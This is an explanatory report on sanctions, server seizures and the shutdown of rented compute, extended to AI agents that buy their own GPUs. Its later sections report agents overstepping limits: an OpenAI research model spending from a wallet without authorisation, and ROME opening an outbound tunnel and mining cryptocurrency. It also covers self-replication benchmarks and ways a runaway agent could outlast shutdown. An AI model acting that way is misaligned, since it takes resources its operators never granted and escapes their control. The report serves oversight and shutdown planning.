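When a government puts a person or company on a sanctions list, everyone bound by its laws, including sellers, has to stop dealing with them. The US Treasury's July 2025 notice, *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, sets out the rules for Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg. Americans must block any Aeza property they hold and report it to OFAC. They need a licence to provide services to Aeza or receive services from it.

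The ban on receiving services applies even to services a customer has already paid for. Suppose an American firm paid a host $1,200 in January for a year's use of a server, and OFAC listed the host at the start of July. The firm would have to stop using the server unless OFAC gave customers time to leave, and it would need a licence to accept a $600 refund for the unused six months.

If the customer is on a US sanctions list, an American cloud company has to stop the service and freeze any credit in the account instead of refunding it.

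The rules also cover companies in which listed people together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Three of Aeza's managers each own 33% of it. If two of them held the same stakes in a second hosting company, Americans would have to treat that company as blocked too, even if it wasn't on any list. OFAC can also fine a company that breaks the rules unknowingly.

Foreign companies often obey US sanctions because they need American banks, software or customers. In August 2026, OFAC listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that ran email and websites for activists, as a terrorist organisation. The US-based registry for .org names suspended its domain, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request*. Whittaker (2026) reports in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions to silence its critics* that the collective's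 Italian bank condemned the sanctions as political but froze its account, saying that refusing would endanger the bank's survival. The collective announced its closure on September 6, eleven days after the listing, without a police raid or a court order. The closure shut down about 16,000 email accounts and 1,500 websites.

Britain and Australia keep their own sanctions lists. In November 2025, they and the United States sanctioned Media Land and ML.Cloud, two Russian hosting companies whose customers included ransomware gangs. Australians, and anyone in Australia, can now be jailed for up to ten years for dealing with either company, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP supports government sanctions on two dark web services and their operators* (2025). In *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, the National Crime Agency predicts that the sanctions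 will make it harder for criminals to carry out and profit from their schemes. Neither notice reports that any server went offline.

### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On July 18, 2025, the EU put Nayara on its sanctions list, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's services, including email and cloud access. Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff so that its employees could still write to each other, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*.

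Nayara said it had "fully paid-up licences" and that Microsoft was blocking access to Nayara's own data as well as to Microsoft's products. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, Nayara complained that it had received no notice and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Even if that is true, EU sanctions apply to Microsoft's subsidiaries, staff and data centres in the EU, so Microsoft had good reason to worry about EU law if any of them helped to provide Nayara's services.

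Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for help under Section 9 of India's arbitration law, which lets a court protect one side temporarily while arbitrators deal with the dispute. This suits a service cut-off because a refinery can't wait months to have its email restored. On July 28, Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice to Microsoft, formally calling on it to respond.

Microsoft restored the services before the next hearing on July 30, so Nayara had lost them for less than two weeks. Nayara's lawyers still asked the judge, Kaurav, to proceed with the main application. He saw no reason to keep it pending and let Nayara withdraw it, with permission to return if the problem recurred, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*.

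The headline *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (WorldECR, 2025) overstates the outcome. Nayara told WorldECR that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but the court never decided whether Microsoft had broken the contract.

Microsoft suddenly cut off Nayara's services even though Nayara had paid in full. Nayara could contest this in court, and its lawsuit probably helped, because Microsoft restored the services two days after the court's notice. But Microsoft was also talking to the EU about keeping the services running, and Nayara says it has about 8% of India's refining capacity, so a small company with the same contract might have waited longer.

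The quick settlement also meant Microsoft avoided a possible conflict between an Indian court order and EU law. If the court had ordered it to restore Nayara's services while EU law forbade them, Microsoft would have had to disobey the court, break EU law, or find a way to serve Nayara entirely from outside the EU.

### Other ways to contest a cut-off

Nayara challenged the seller's decision, but a customer who thinks the sanctions listing itself is wrong has to challenge the government that made it, for example by petitioning OFAC for removal or suing in the EU's courts. A customer who can't get off the list may still get a licence for a particular service. The sanctions normally stay in force while the customer waits, so a one-year prepaid contract could easily expire before there is a decision.

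Sanctions can affect individuals just as severely. Whittaker reports that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to an Amazon account, a credit card and Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned her in 2025. Suing one of those companies would not have restored her access to the other two services.

These remedies give anyone who wants a machine turned off a reason to keep good records. A provider is less likely to have to turn the machine back on if it can show a court which order it received and which account the order covered.

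### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies advertise that they will ignore complaints and police requests. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, calls them bulletproof hosts. They knowingly rent to criminals, and they increasingly resell machines rented from legitimate companies that may not know who is using them. If a bulletproof host refuses to turn off one of these servers, the legitimate company might do it.

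Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, advertised that after receiving a police request, it would move the customer to a shell company and reactivate the server, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). It kept hosting a forum that sold sexual images of children despite notices from police in Germany, Canada and Australia.

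Stark Industries, a host that Russian hackers used heavily, kept its network running by changing its name. Recorded Future (2025) found that Stark was already moving the Russian part of its infrastructure by April 10, 2025, before news reports revealed on May 8 that the EU was about to sanction its owners. Soon after the sanctions took effect on May 20, the business was trading as THE.Hosting under a Dutch company, WorkTitans. According to webhosting.today (2026), the security firm GreyNoise found the same hardware fingerprints on both networks, which suggests that the machines stayed the same and only the owner on paper changed.

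On May 18, 2026, Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers, 363 days after the sanctions (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). THE.Hosting then told customers that the data on their servers was permanently lost. Customers who had prepaid and done nothing wrong would have lost their data too, with little hope of a refund from a company under criminal investigation.

The investigators also arrested two men. According to Willkie (2026), the investigators believe that one ran WorkTitans as a front for the sanctioned company and that the other connected its servers to the internet. The second man, Andrey Nesterenko, who runs the network company MIRhosting, denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. No court had convicted him or MIRhosting by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian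 hackers to attack Europe* (2026).

Dutch prosecutors accuse both men of making economic resources available to sanctioned companies. Data centres and carriers across the EU will have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers if that charge succeeds against a firm that only supplied connectivity.

### How fast a seizure can be

Police can act much faster if they have already prepared the case. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, another Russian host, on February 11, 2025, according to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions on Russia-based ransomware* (2025). Dutch police seized 127 of the company's servers in Amsterdam the next day, The Record reported in *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers used by sanctioned hosting*. They had been running a long investigation of their own, though the Netherlands wasn't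 one of the countries that announced the sanctions.

European police took down the infrastructure of First VPN, a service that helped ransomware gangs hide, in May 2026, and US sanctions followed in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). If the aim is to stop the machines, seizing them before announcing sanctions is better, because an announcement gives the host time to move them.

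Seizing servers may not stop a tenant who can afford to rent elsewhere. In July 2025, a Europol operation took down 100 servers used by NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic. By Christmas the group was attacking France's postal service, according to The Next Web.

Police sometimes seize a server to collect evidence rather than to stop what it is running. On October 13, 2026, Dutch police took a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati from an Amsterdam data centre because US authorities had asked for its data through a mutual legal assistance request, a formal request from one country to another for evidence. The collective had closed five weeks earlier. According to CircleID, police were copying the data and expected to return the hardware. Anyone requesting a seizure to stop a workload should therefore ask what will happen to the machine afterwards.

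A foreign government can do little about the machines if local police won't help. US prosecutors have charged three people from St Petersburg over Media Land, according to KYMA's *Three Russian nationals indicted on cybercrime charges* (2026). Police in other countries could arrest them if they travelled, but that wouldn't turn off a server in Russia.

### What came back

Aeza's network was still active more than a year after the US sanctions. The Record reported that the United States and Britain also sanctioned Hypercore in November 2025 as a front for Aeza. *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026) reports that sensors monitoring for suspicious traffic recorded 8,835 events from Aeza's network in one week of October 2026, after none the week before. Of these, 8,816 came from a single address, so the total is weak evidence of how many customers Aeza still had.

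A second set of sensors recorded only 31 sessions from the network behind THE.Hosting that week, down about 82% from the week before. The seizure may explain much of the drop, but these sensors detect machines that contact other people's computers. They would probably miss a server that was running a language model without making such contact.

### Domain names and network connections

Seizing a website's domain name leaves its servers running. The FBI seized virtualine.net under a court order in October 2026, but the Justice Department said in its announcement that Virtualine was still hosting a forum's new website. The blockchain research firm TRM Labs warned that a domain seizure doesn't show that customers have lost their servers (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*).

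A domain registry has to obey the law of the country where it is based, even if the website's owner lives elsewhere. US sanctions affected an Italian collective's .org domain because the .org registry is based in the US. A Russian registry would not have had to enforce them. Many rented servers don't need a domain name, because their tenants connect by IP address.

Cutting the network connection does more, because it would end an attack on other computers and stop any program that depends on a remote AI model. It would not stop a program that runs its model on the same machine.

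A carrier can cut off a whole hosting company if it is that company's only connection to the internet. WorkTitans connected only through MIRhosting, which the EU had not sanctioned in 2025. After a newspaper linked the two networks to attacks on Danish government bodies, MIRhosting paused its services to WorkTitans as a precaution. MIRhosting said it had found no sign that the services it controlled had been used to influence Danish elections.

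Most hosts connect to the internet through more than one carrier, so CISA wants carriers to act together. Its voluntary guidance suggests a common code under which carriers would block a network's malicious addresses for a set time, such as 90 days, then ask for proof that the abusive customers had gone. If nothing had changed, they would block the addresses again.

Blocks also need frequent updates. A bulletproof host can get a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there, so a filter based on the old number may fail within a week. A filter on the addresses would last until the host changed those as well. CISA warns that broad filters can cut off innocent customers, because bulletproof hosts often occupy only a small part of someone else's network.

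### Orders on a marketplace without an operator

Akash has no operator that a court could order to close a lease, but an order could still go to several people and companies around it:

| Who could receive an order | What they could do | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Turn off the workload | Keep the tenant from renting elsewhere |
| The host's data centre or carrier | Cut the power or connection | Affect other hosts |
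| The company behind Akash Console | Close deployments it manages for customers | Close leases held in a customer's own wallet |
| Domain registry | Take a website offline | Affect existing leases |
| Developers | Write a change to the program | Make token holders approve it |

A government or court order is most useful when it is directed at the host. The host can turn off the workload even during a reclamation window, and a court is unlikely to accept a private promise of 30 days' notice as a reason to keep an illegal service running.

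If a tenant rents machines from hosts in Texas, Amsterdam and Singapore, a US court can order the Texan host to cut off service. US authorities would need help from the Netherlands and Singapore to stop the other two, and the tenant could rent a fourth machine in the meantime. Investigators would do better to find all the leases first and coordinate the orders so that the hosts act on the same day.

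It is unclear whether any Akash host has received such an order, because hosts needn't publish them and some orders require secrecy. In a recent comparable case, in November 2026, the FBI seized the domain of a server running Mastodon, free software that anyone can use to run a small social network. The server hosted explicit and potentially illegal content. IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) explains that Mastodon is neither a single company nor a single website. The seizure covered one server's domain, and an order to one Akash host would likewise leave the others running.

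OFAC's sanctions list can include cryptocurrency wallets. Because bidding is automatic, an American host that didn't check wallets against the list could rent a machine to a sanctioned tenant overnight and be fined for it. Checking takes little effort, but it would catch only tenants who kept using a listed wallet.

The United States has also tried to sanction a program directly. In 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and listed the addresses of its programs. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that OFAC couldn't block the programs that nobody could change, because nobody owned them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That ruling might protect Akash less, because its token holders can vote to change the marketplace's program.

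## AI agents that buy their own computing power

Turning off a tenant's machine does little good if the tenant rents another a few minutes later. An AI agent could do that at any hour without asking anyone, and several companies now sell tools that make it easy. Agents have already rented machines through their operators' accounts. There is much less evidence that an agent could get its own money, open its own account and keep running after its operator tried to shut it down.

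### What the products offer

Hyperbolic's AgentKit lets a language model rent GPUs on the company's marketplace. The agent reads the list of available machines, works out how much memory and processing power its job needs, and picks the most cost-effective one. It then buys Hyperbolic credit with stablecoins, spends the credit on the rental and logs in. Hyperbolic calls this the first AI agent that can acquire its own computing power, and predicts that agents will use it to launch swarms of other agents and to train themselves. The company does not say how many agents have rented GPUs this way.

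Although the agent pays in stablecoins, it receives ordinary account credit, which Hyperbolic should be able to freeze.

io.net, a marketplace for GPUs from many independent owners, launched a similar product on March 25, 2026. According to the company's press release in The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), agents can start groups of GPUs, run their work and release the machines without a person's help. Gaurav Sharma, io.net's chief executive, said that as agents become more capable, their dependence on humans "becomes the bottleneck". The company's marketing also listed identity checks among the human barriers that the product would remove.

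According to io.net's documentation, *Agent Cloud*, an agent still needs an API key from the dashboard of an io.net account. Somebody has to open that account, and io.net can link every later rental to it. The agent can then make each purchase without a person, but io.net can suspend the account.

Once connected, the agent can browse hardware, estimate prices, and start, extend or destroy rentals. By default, a rental runs until somebody destroys it or the credit runs out. io.net charges for the first hour at the start and then every few minutes. The account's owner should therefore destroy the rental as well as revoke the agent's key.

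io.net has also changed how agents should pay. In the September 2026 version of *Agent Cloud*, an agent that ran short of credit could settle the bill and continue, with no mention of asking anyone. By December, the agent was supposed to warn the owner when less than 24 hours of credit remained, and to get approval before topping up. This is a real improvement, but it may depend on the agent following instructions. io.net matches a payment to a quote by its exact amount, so a payment that the owner approved looks the same as one that the agent made on its own. A single top-up can be as large as $10,000. An owner who wants a firm limit should keep less than that in any wallet the agent can use.

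Larger companies are also starting to let agents make purchases. Cloudflare now lets agents create an account, start a paid subscription and register a domain name for their users. A human must accept the terms of service, but the agent can do the rest. This means there is still a person who agreed to a contract with Cloudflare, which helps if something goes wrong.

### Paying by web request

Card payments are a poor fit for agents that make many tiny purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus $0.30, at which a seller would pay a fee of about 30 cents on a 10-cent sale. x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, avoids this fee by using stablecoins. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web response code that had been little used for years.

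A typical payment has four steps:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as an answer from a model or an hour on a GPU.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount, usually in USDC, and sends its request again with the authorisation attached.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The server then provides what the agent asked for.

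io.net uses a variation. If an agent requests a machine that costs more than its remaining credit, io.net replies with a quote, for example 16.04 USDC. The agent sends exactly that amount and repeats the request. If it sends 17 USDC, it gets no credit and its owner has to ask for a manual refund.

Before an x402 payment goes through, the server can refuse the customer, the facilitator can decline to submit the authorisation, and USDC's issuer can freeze the agent's wallet. None of these actions stops a machine that is already paid for, just as freezing a gift card doesn't, and there is no card company to reverse the payment.

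### How much agents spend this way

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026, and Google, Cloudflare, Stripe and AWS have all built the protocol into products. But the blockchain doesn't record whether an agent or a person made a payment. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), it also doesn't distinguish x402 payments from other authorised USDC transfers, so a simple count gives only an upper limit.

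Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, looked more closely at Base, one of the two main blockchains for x402. They narrowed the count to transfers that a known facilitator had submitted, and found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They then traced where each wallet's money had come from and whether it ever left the group of wallets it started in:

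| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 64% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the money went outside any group they could identify | 15% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025. Inflating the payment count is nearly free for whoever does it, because the facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost the facilitators about $356,000. They don't call the internal payments fake, because some may be a legitimate company's bookkeeping for its customers' agents.

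Only $187,861 can be shown to have reached a service in x402's main catalogue. Genuine independent spending was therefore between that amount and $20.3 million, the total that could not be proven fictitious. At $2 an hour for an H100, the lower figure would have been enough to rent 14 of the chips for the whole 280 days, and the higher figure about 1,500. Since x402 is also used to pay for data and other services, spending on GPUs must have been well below the higher figure.

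io.net takes its payments on Solana, the other main blockchain, where Ling and colleagues had to use a cruder method. They counted 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million. That count could miss io.net's customers, because it includes only payments that a registered facilitator submitted, and io.net accepts a plain transfer.

### Agents that overspent or used what they weren't given

An agent with access to its operator's cloud account can rent too much computing power even without a cryptocurrency wallet. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an agent used its operator's AWS account to start five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors. It was scanning a hobbyists' network, a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. AWS reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked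 the hobbyists' community for donations.

This agent had an account with no spending cap and made a bad choice of machine. Nothing suggests that it was trying to escape or keep itself running. For anyone planning a shutdown, the case is useful mainly for showing how much an agent can rent in a day with ordinary credentials.

Agents have also spent money without permission. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay the fees on a test network. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens, then spent from a funded wallet without authorisation. Test tokens have little real value, so the loss was trivial. But the model treated a lack of funds as another obstacle to its task, and it might do the same with a wallet that held real money.

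The best-known case involves ROME, an agentic model from a team affiliated with Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the training servers early one morning for probing the internal network and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred across several training runs, they compared the alert times with the model's logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code.

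In one episode, ROME opened a connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address, which could have let someone get past a firewall that blocks incoming connections. In another, it used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team responded with tighter restrictions and more safety training, and that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately replied to Axios' questions.

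The AI agent ROME diverted GPUs that its team had already set up to mine cryptocurrency. It didn't buy any computing power, so the team could stop the mining by turning off its own machines. An agent that kept the proceeds from mining could in principle use them to rent computing power elsewhere, though a handful of GPUs would earn money slowly.

### Tests of whether models can obtain computing power

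The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The tasks run in a closed environment, with simulated cloud providers and payment companies where possible.

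In 2025, AISI's *RepliBench* tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. Given ten attempts, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when tested on the hardest versions. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple identity check and struggled to set up copies of themselves that would keep running.

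AISI expected the identity-check result to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after the test. A later update, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covers 11 of the 20 groups:

| When | Best results |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Below 5% success |
| Summer 2025 | Above 60% success for two models |

Across the four areas, models again did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access. AISI thought real-world success was unlikely at the time, because a model would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. These scores are more than a year old, so they would be a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

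*Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article about computing costs as an obstacle for runaway AI, describes a May 2026 demonstration of AI self-copying by Palisade Research, a non-profit. From a single prompt, Alibaba's Qwen model broke into a vulnerable server, installed a working copy of itself there, and repeated the process from the copy, crossing four machines in under three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed Palisade's test 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released less than a year earlier.

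METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in 2023 that agents able to sustain and copy themselves were unlikely in the near term because models struggled with long tasks. It also warned that once a model had this ability, limiting what it could do might become much harder. The Palisade results largely refute the first conclusion as it applies to copying. They are weaker evidence about whether agents can pay for computing power, because the model took over its machines instead of renting them.

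No known AI system has yet done all of this outside a laboratory. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) lists breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment as having already happened. It describes a full escape as hypothetical but perhaps near.

### How much is for rent

The size of GPU marketplaces matters because a runaway agent can rent only what somebody offers. The available figures come from the marketplaces themselves and measure different things. io.net advertises more than 10,000 GPUs in over 130 countries. Vast.ai has more than 10,000 listings, some of which offer several GPUs. Akash's customers had spent $5 million on computing since the network began, according to *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026).

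Anyone can download a strong open-weight model. One copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for the model and some working space. Renting them at $2 an hour each costs $11,520 a month.

io.net's advertised GPUs could run about 1,250 copies if they were all H100s in suitable groups, but the true number is smaller because some are weaker chips. Akash's $5 million would have kept about 36 copies running for a year. A large AI company, by contrast, has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

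Even one copy of a model, running on eight chips, can usually serve many agents at once. Smaller models need less hardware and can still be good at narrow tasks such as sending scam messages.

An agent could also rent a cheap server just for its control program and send requests to a model run by a company such as OpenAI. This costs far less than running a model itself, but the company can stop the agent by revoking its API key, even if nobody can find the server.

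### Why a runaway agent might be hard to stop

The main worry is how quickly an agent could replace a lost machine. AkashGuard, a program that checks its services every 30 seconds, won third place at a hackathon that Akash co-hosted in February 2026. When a service fails, AkashGuard uses a language model to diagnose the problem. If the diagnosis is more than 70% certain, it closes the deployment, opens a new one, accepts a host's bid and waits until the replacement works. Javed says this needs no human, "including at 2am".

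This is a sensible tool for keeping a clinic's website online. But such a program can't easily distinguish a host that has cut off an abusive tenant from one that has crashed. A runaway agent with similar software and a funded wallet could be running on another host before the first had finished replying to the complaint.

An agent also benefits from Akash having hosts in different countries. Javed argues that if an attack destroys a data centre in the Middle East, Akash hosts in Seoul and Frankfurt will keep running. Hosts elsewhere would also keep running if a court shut down the host in one country. Akash doesn't require buyers to pass an identity check, so an agent wouldn't face the test that every model failed in AISI's first trial.

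### Why the markets might limit it

A runaway agent has to pay for rented computing power every month, and honest sales through x402 would be unlikely to cover the bill. Ling and colleagues found median lifetime earnings of $3.96 among the recipients in the catalogue that had ever received a payment. An agent might earn more from ordinary freelance work or fraud, but those usually involve bank accounts, customers and complaints, which all give investigators leads.

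Whether a group of AI agents grows or shrinks depends on how much each copy earns. Suppose ten copies of a model each cost $11,520 a month to run and earn $15,000, an invented figure. If they spend everything on more copies, their number grows by about 30% a month, and they would fill 10,000 GPUs in about a year and a half. If each copy earned only $11,000, the group would shrink even if nobody intervened.

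Suppose that hosts catch some of the copies at the start of each month, shut them down before they earn anything, and keep the rent. With earnings of $15,000, the group shrinks as long as hosts catch more than about 23% of the copies every month.

An agent that loses its Runpod account also loses its credit, but on Akash it could recover its unspent escrow and rent again. Shutting down its machine and freezing its funds at the same time, where the token's issuer can freeze them, would therefore do more to stop it than shutting down one machine after another.

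The machines are also easier to find than "decentralised" suggests. A home graphics card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a 500-gigabyte model would need more than 20 of them. Groups of eight H100s are mostly in professional data centres, which have a landlord, a power contract and a network carrier. A large population of copies would have to rent a noticeable share of these machines, which would raise prices and draw attention from honest customers who could no longer get them.

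These limits are much better at preventing a huge population of copies than a small one. Ten copies need 80 chips, too few to affect prices noticeably. Those chips would cost $115,200 a month, which is a lot for an agent to earn without being noticed but well within what a criminal or a reckless owner could supply. The marketplaces' small size therefore offers little protection if a person is paying.

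### Stealing instead of renting

An agent that can break into other people's systems may not need to rent computing power. Сизов reports that an autonomous AI hacker spent two weeks trying unsuccessfully to steal the search company Perplexity's access to Amazon's AI service, so that it could run advanced models at Perplexity's expense. A human was apparently directing such attempts, but an agent acting alone would have the same motive.

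Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks unauthorised copies may be most likely inside AI companies, which already have the hardware and software for running powerful models. A model could, for example, use the keys of an employee who was on holiday, and he thinks this might not be noticed in time. Other researchers warn that identity checks and the need for money may only delay unauthorised copying.

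The owner of stolen computing power can at least turn it off without asking a marketplace or a court. But the theft is hard to notice, especially when it uses prepaid capacity that was sitting idle and so adds nothing to the bill.

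## How long prepaid compute keeps running, and terms that shorten it

An operator who decides to shut down an agent needs to know how long its machines could keep running. The operator can calculate this from the money left, the machines' hourly cost and the time it takes somebody to turn them off.

### The basic calculation

If nobody acts, a machine that costs r dollars per hour will run for B/r hours on a balance of B dollars. At $1 an hour, $500 of credit lasts 500 hours, or about 21 days.

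If somebody can stop the machine after a delay d, the remaining runtime T is whichever comes first:

T = min(B/r, d)

The delay d starts when the operator decides to stop the machine. It includes the time to find the host, persuade it and wait out any notice period, so d isn't zero even if the contract allows immediate suspension. If several parties can stop the machine, d is the delay of the fastest one.

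A workload that can continue on any of several machines lasts as long as the longest-running one, so T is the largest of the individual values. If a workload needs two resources at once, it lasts only until the first one runs out. For example, an agent's control program might run on a server with 20 days left but rely on a remote model with five days of credit left. After five days, the server is still running, but the agent can't do much without the model.

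These formulas assume that nobody adds money, that the agent earns nothing, and that it doesn't move its work or money somewhere else.

### Three resources compared

In an example from Akash Network, a deployment runs for 5,000 blocks, or about 8.3 hours, and costs 4.25 ACT, which is 0.51 ACT an hour. At that rate, the example's 5 ACT deposit would last about 9.8 hours, and 1,000 ACT would last about 82 days.

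However, the example gives the winning bid as 0.0085 ACT per block, ten times the amount it then deducts. At the bid price, 5 ACT would last about an hour and 1,000 ACT about eight days. The same calculation for a real lease needs the price recorded on the chain. The comparison below uses the lower price.

Suppose an agent can keep working on any one of three resources, and its operator contacts all three sellers on the first day. The Akash host has promised 720 hours' notice and gives it immediately. The marketplace takes two days to act and the cloud company three, both invented figures:

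| Resource | If nobody acts | Delay before somebody stops it | Remaining runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash lease with 1,000 ACT | 82 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| $500 of marketplace credit at $1 an hour | 21 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Six-month cloud reservation | 182 days | 3 days | 3 days |

The agent runs for 182 days if nobody acts and 30 days if everyone does. The cloud reservation is by far the longest contract, but the provider can suspend the customer once it accepts that it has grounds. The Akash host has to give notice and wait, so each day it delays giving notice lets the agent run for another day.

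The operator should therefore start with the compute that would keep running longest. Getting the marketplace to act in two hours instead of two days would leave the agent with fewer machines but wouldn't stop it any sooner. If the Akash host switched off its machine on the first day, regardless of what the chain recorded, the agent would last only three days.

A six-month reservation is realistic. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a customer can reserve a Capacity Block for one to 14 days, or for any multiple of seven days up to 182. AWS can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, which could cut about five months from the longest block.

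The table also assumes that all three machines are already running. Marketplace credit doesn't run down while the customer isn't renting anything. If the agent saved its $500 until the Akash lease ended on day 30, it could continue another 21 days, until day 51. Even if the credit isn't paying for a machine yet, the operator should ask the marketplace to freeze it at the start.

The true hourly cost may be higher than the advertised one. According to Vast.ai's billing page, the displayed hourly price excludes charges for uploads and downloads. If these added 25 cents an hour to a $1 machine, $500 would last less than 17 days. An estimate based on the displayed price is therefore a little too long, which is safer for an operator than one that is too short.

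### Earnings and top-ups

If the agent earns a dollars an hour and spends them on the machine, the balance falls by only r − a each hour. As long as a is smaller than r, the formula becomes T = min(B/(r − a), d). For $500 of credit and a machine that costs $1 an hour, the money lasts this long:

| Agent's income per hour | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| None | 21 days |
| $0.50 | 42 days |
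| $0.90 | 208 days |
| $1 or more | It never does |

A small error in estimating the agent's income can therefore cause a large error in estimating how long the compute keeps running. If the operator thinks the agent earns 90 cents an hour and it really earns a dollar, the running-time estimate is wrong by an unlimited amount. But income doesn't change d. If the marketplace closes the account on day two, the agent loses the machine that day, however much it earns.

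The operator's own money can have the same effect. Akash Network's *Automatic Escrow Top Up* (2024) proposes adding money to a deployment whenever its balance is low, so that customers don't lose their service by forgetting to pay. When such a feature is enabled, B has to include all the money available for top-ups. A deployment at 0.51 ACT an hour with 20 ACT in escrow appears to have about 39 hours left, but it has about 165 days if another 2,000 ACT is available for top-ups.

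A machine may keep running for days after its operator turns off automatic top-ups. Vast.ai recommends setting top-ups to start when about a day's or a week's spending remains. If an operator chooses a week and later removes the card, the machine will usually have at least a week left.

Akash's documentation recommends keeping enough money in escrow to cover 30 to 90 days for services that should run indefinitely. It also suggests adding 50 to 100% to any estimate of the funds a deployment will need. This is good advice for a company website, but an agent funded this way could run for three months after its operator wanted it stopped.

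### Buying compute that is easy to stop

The most useful precaution an operator can take when buying compute is to own the account and give the agent limited permission to use it. On Akash, one wallet can pay for deployments that another creates, so the operator can hold the paying wallet, give the agent the other one, and later withdraw the permission with a single command (Akash Network, *Authorized Spend*).

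Withdrawing permission stops new deposits from that wallet, but money already in escrow probably stays there, and other people may still be able to add more. The operator should therefore also keep a copy of the agent's wallet key, which is needed to close the deployment.

Small, frequent deposits limit B. Suppose the operator pays for a $1-an-hour machine every Monday and always keeps two days' money in reserve. The balance is $216 (nine days) just after a payment and $48 (two days) just before the next, so if the operator stops paying, the machine will run for between two and nine more days. Daily payments with a one-day reserve would reduce this to between one and two days, but the service could then be off by Sunday if the person responsible for paying falls ill on a Friday.

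Shorter rentals work in much the same way. Instead of reserving a six-month Capacity Block, a company could buy thirteen two-week blocks, one after another. It would never be committed to more than two weeks, as long as it didn't buy the later blocks early. But the next block might be more expensive, or AWS might have none left, so a research team that needs the same 64 machines until June may reasonably prefer the long reservation.

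It also helps if the agent can't transfer its credit to someone else. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* specifies that ACT has no expiry date and belongs permanently to the account that funded it, so an agent can't send it to another wallet. But the specification also lets the owner convert unused ACT back into AKT, which is transferable, and name a different address to receive it. Credit is hard to move only if its refunds are too, so the safest arrangement is for refunds to go back to the operator's original card or wallet.

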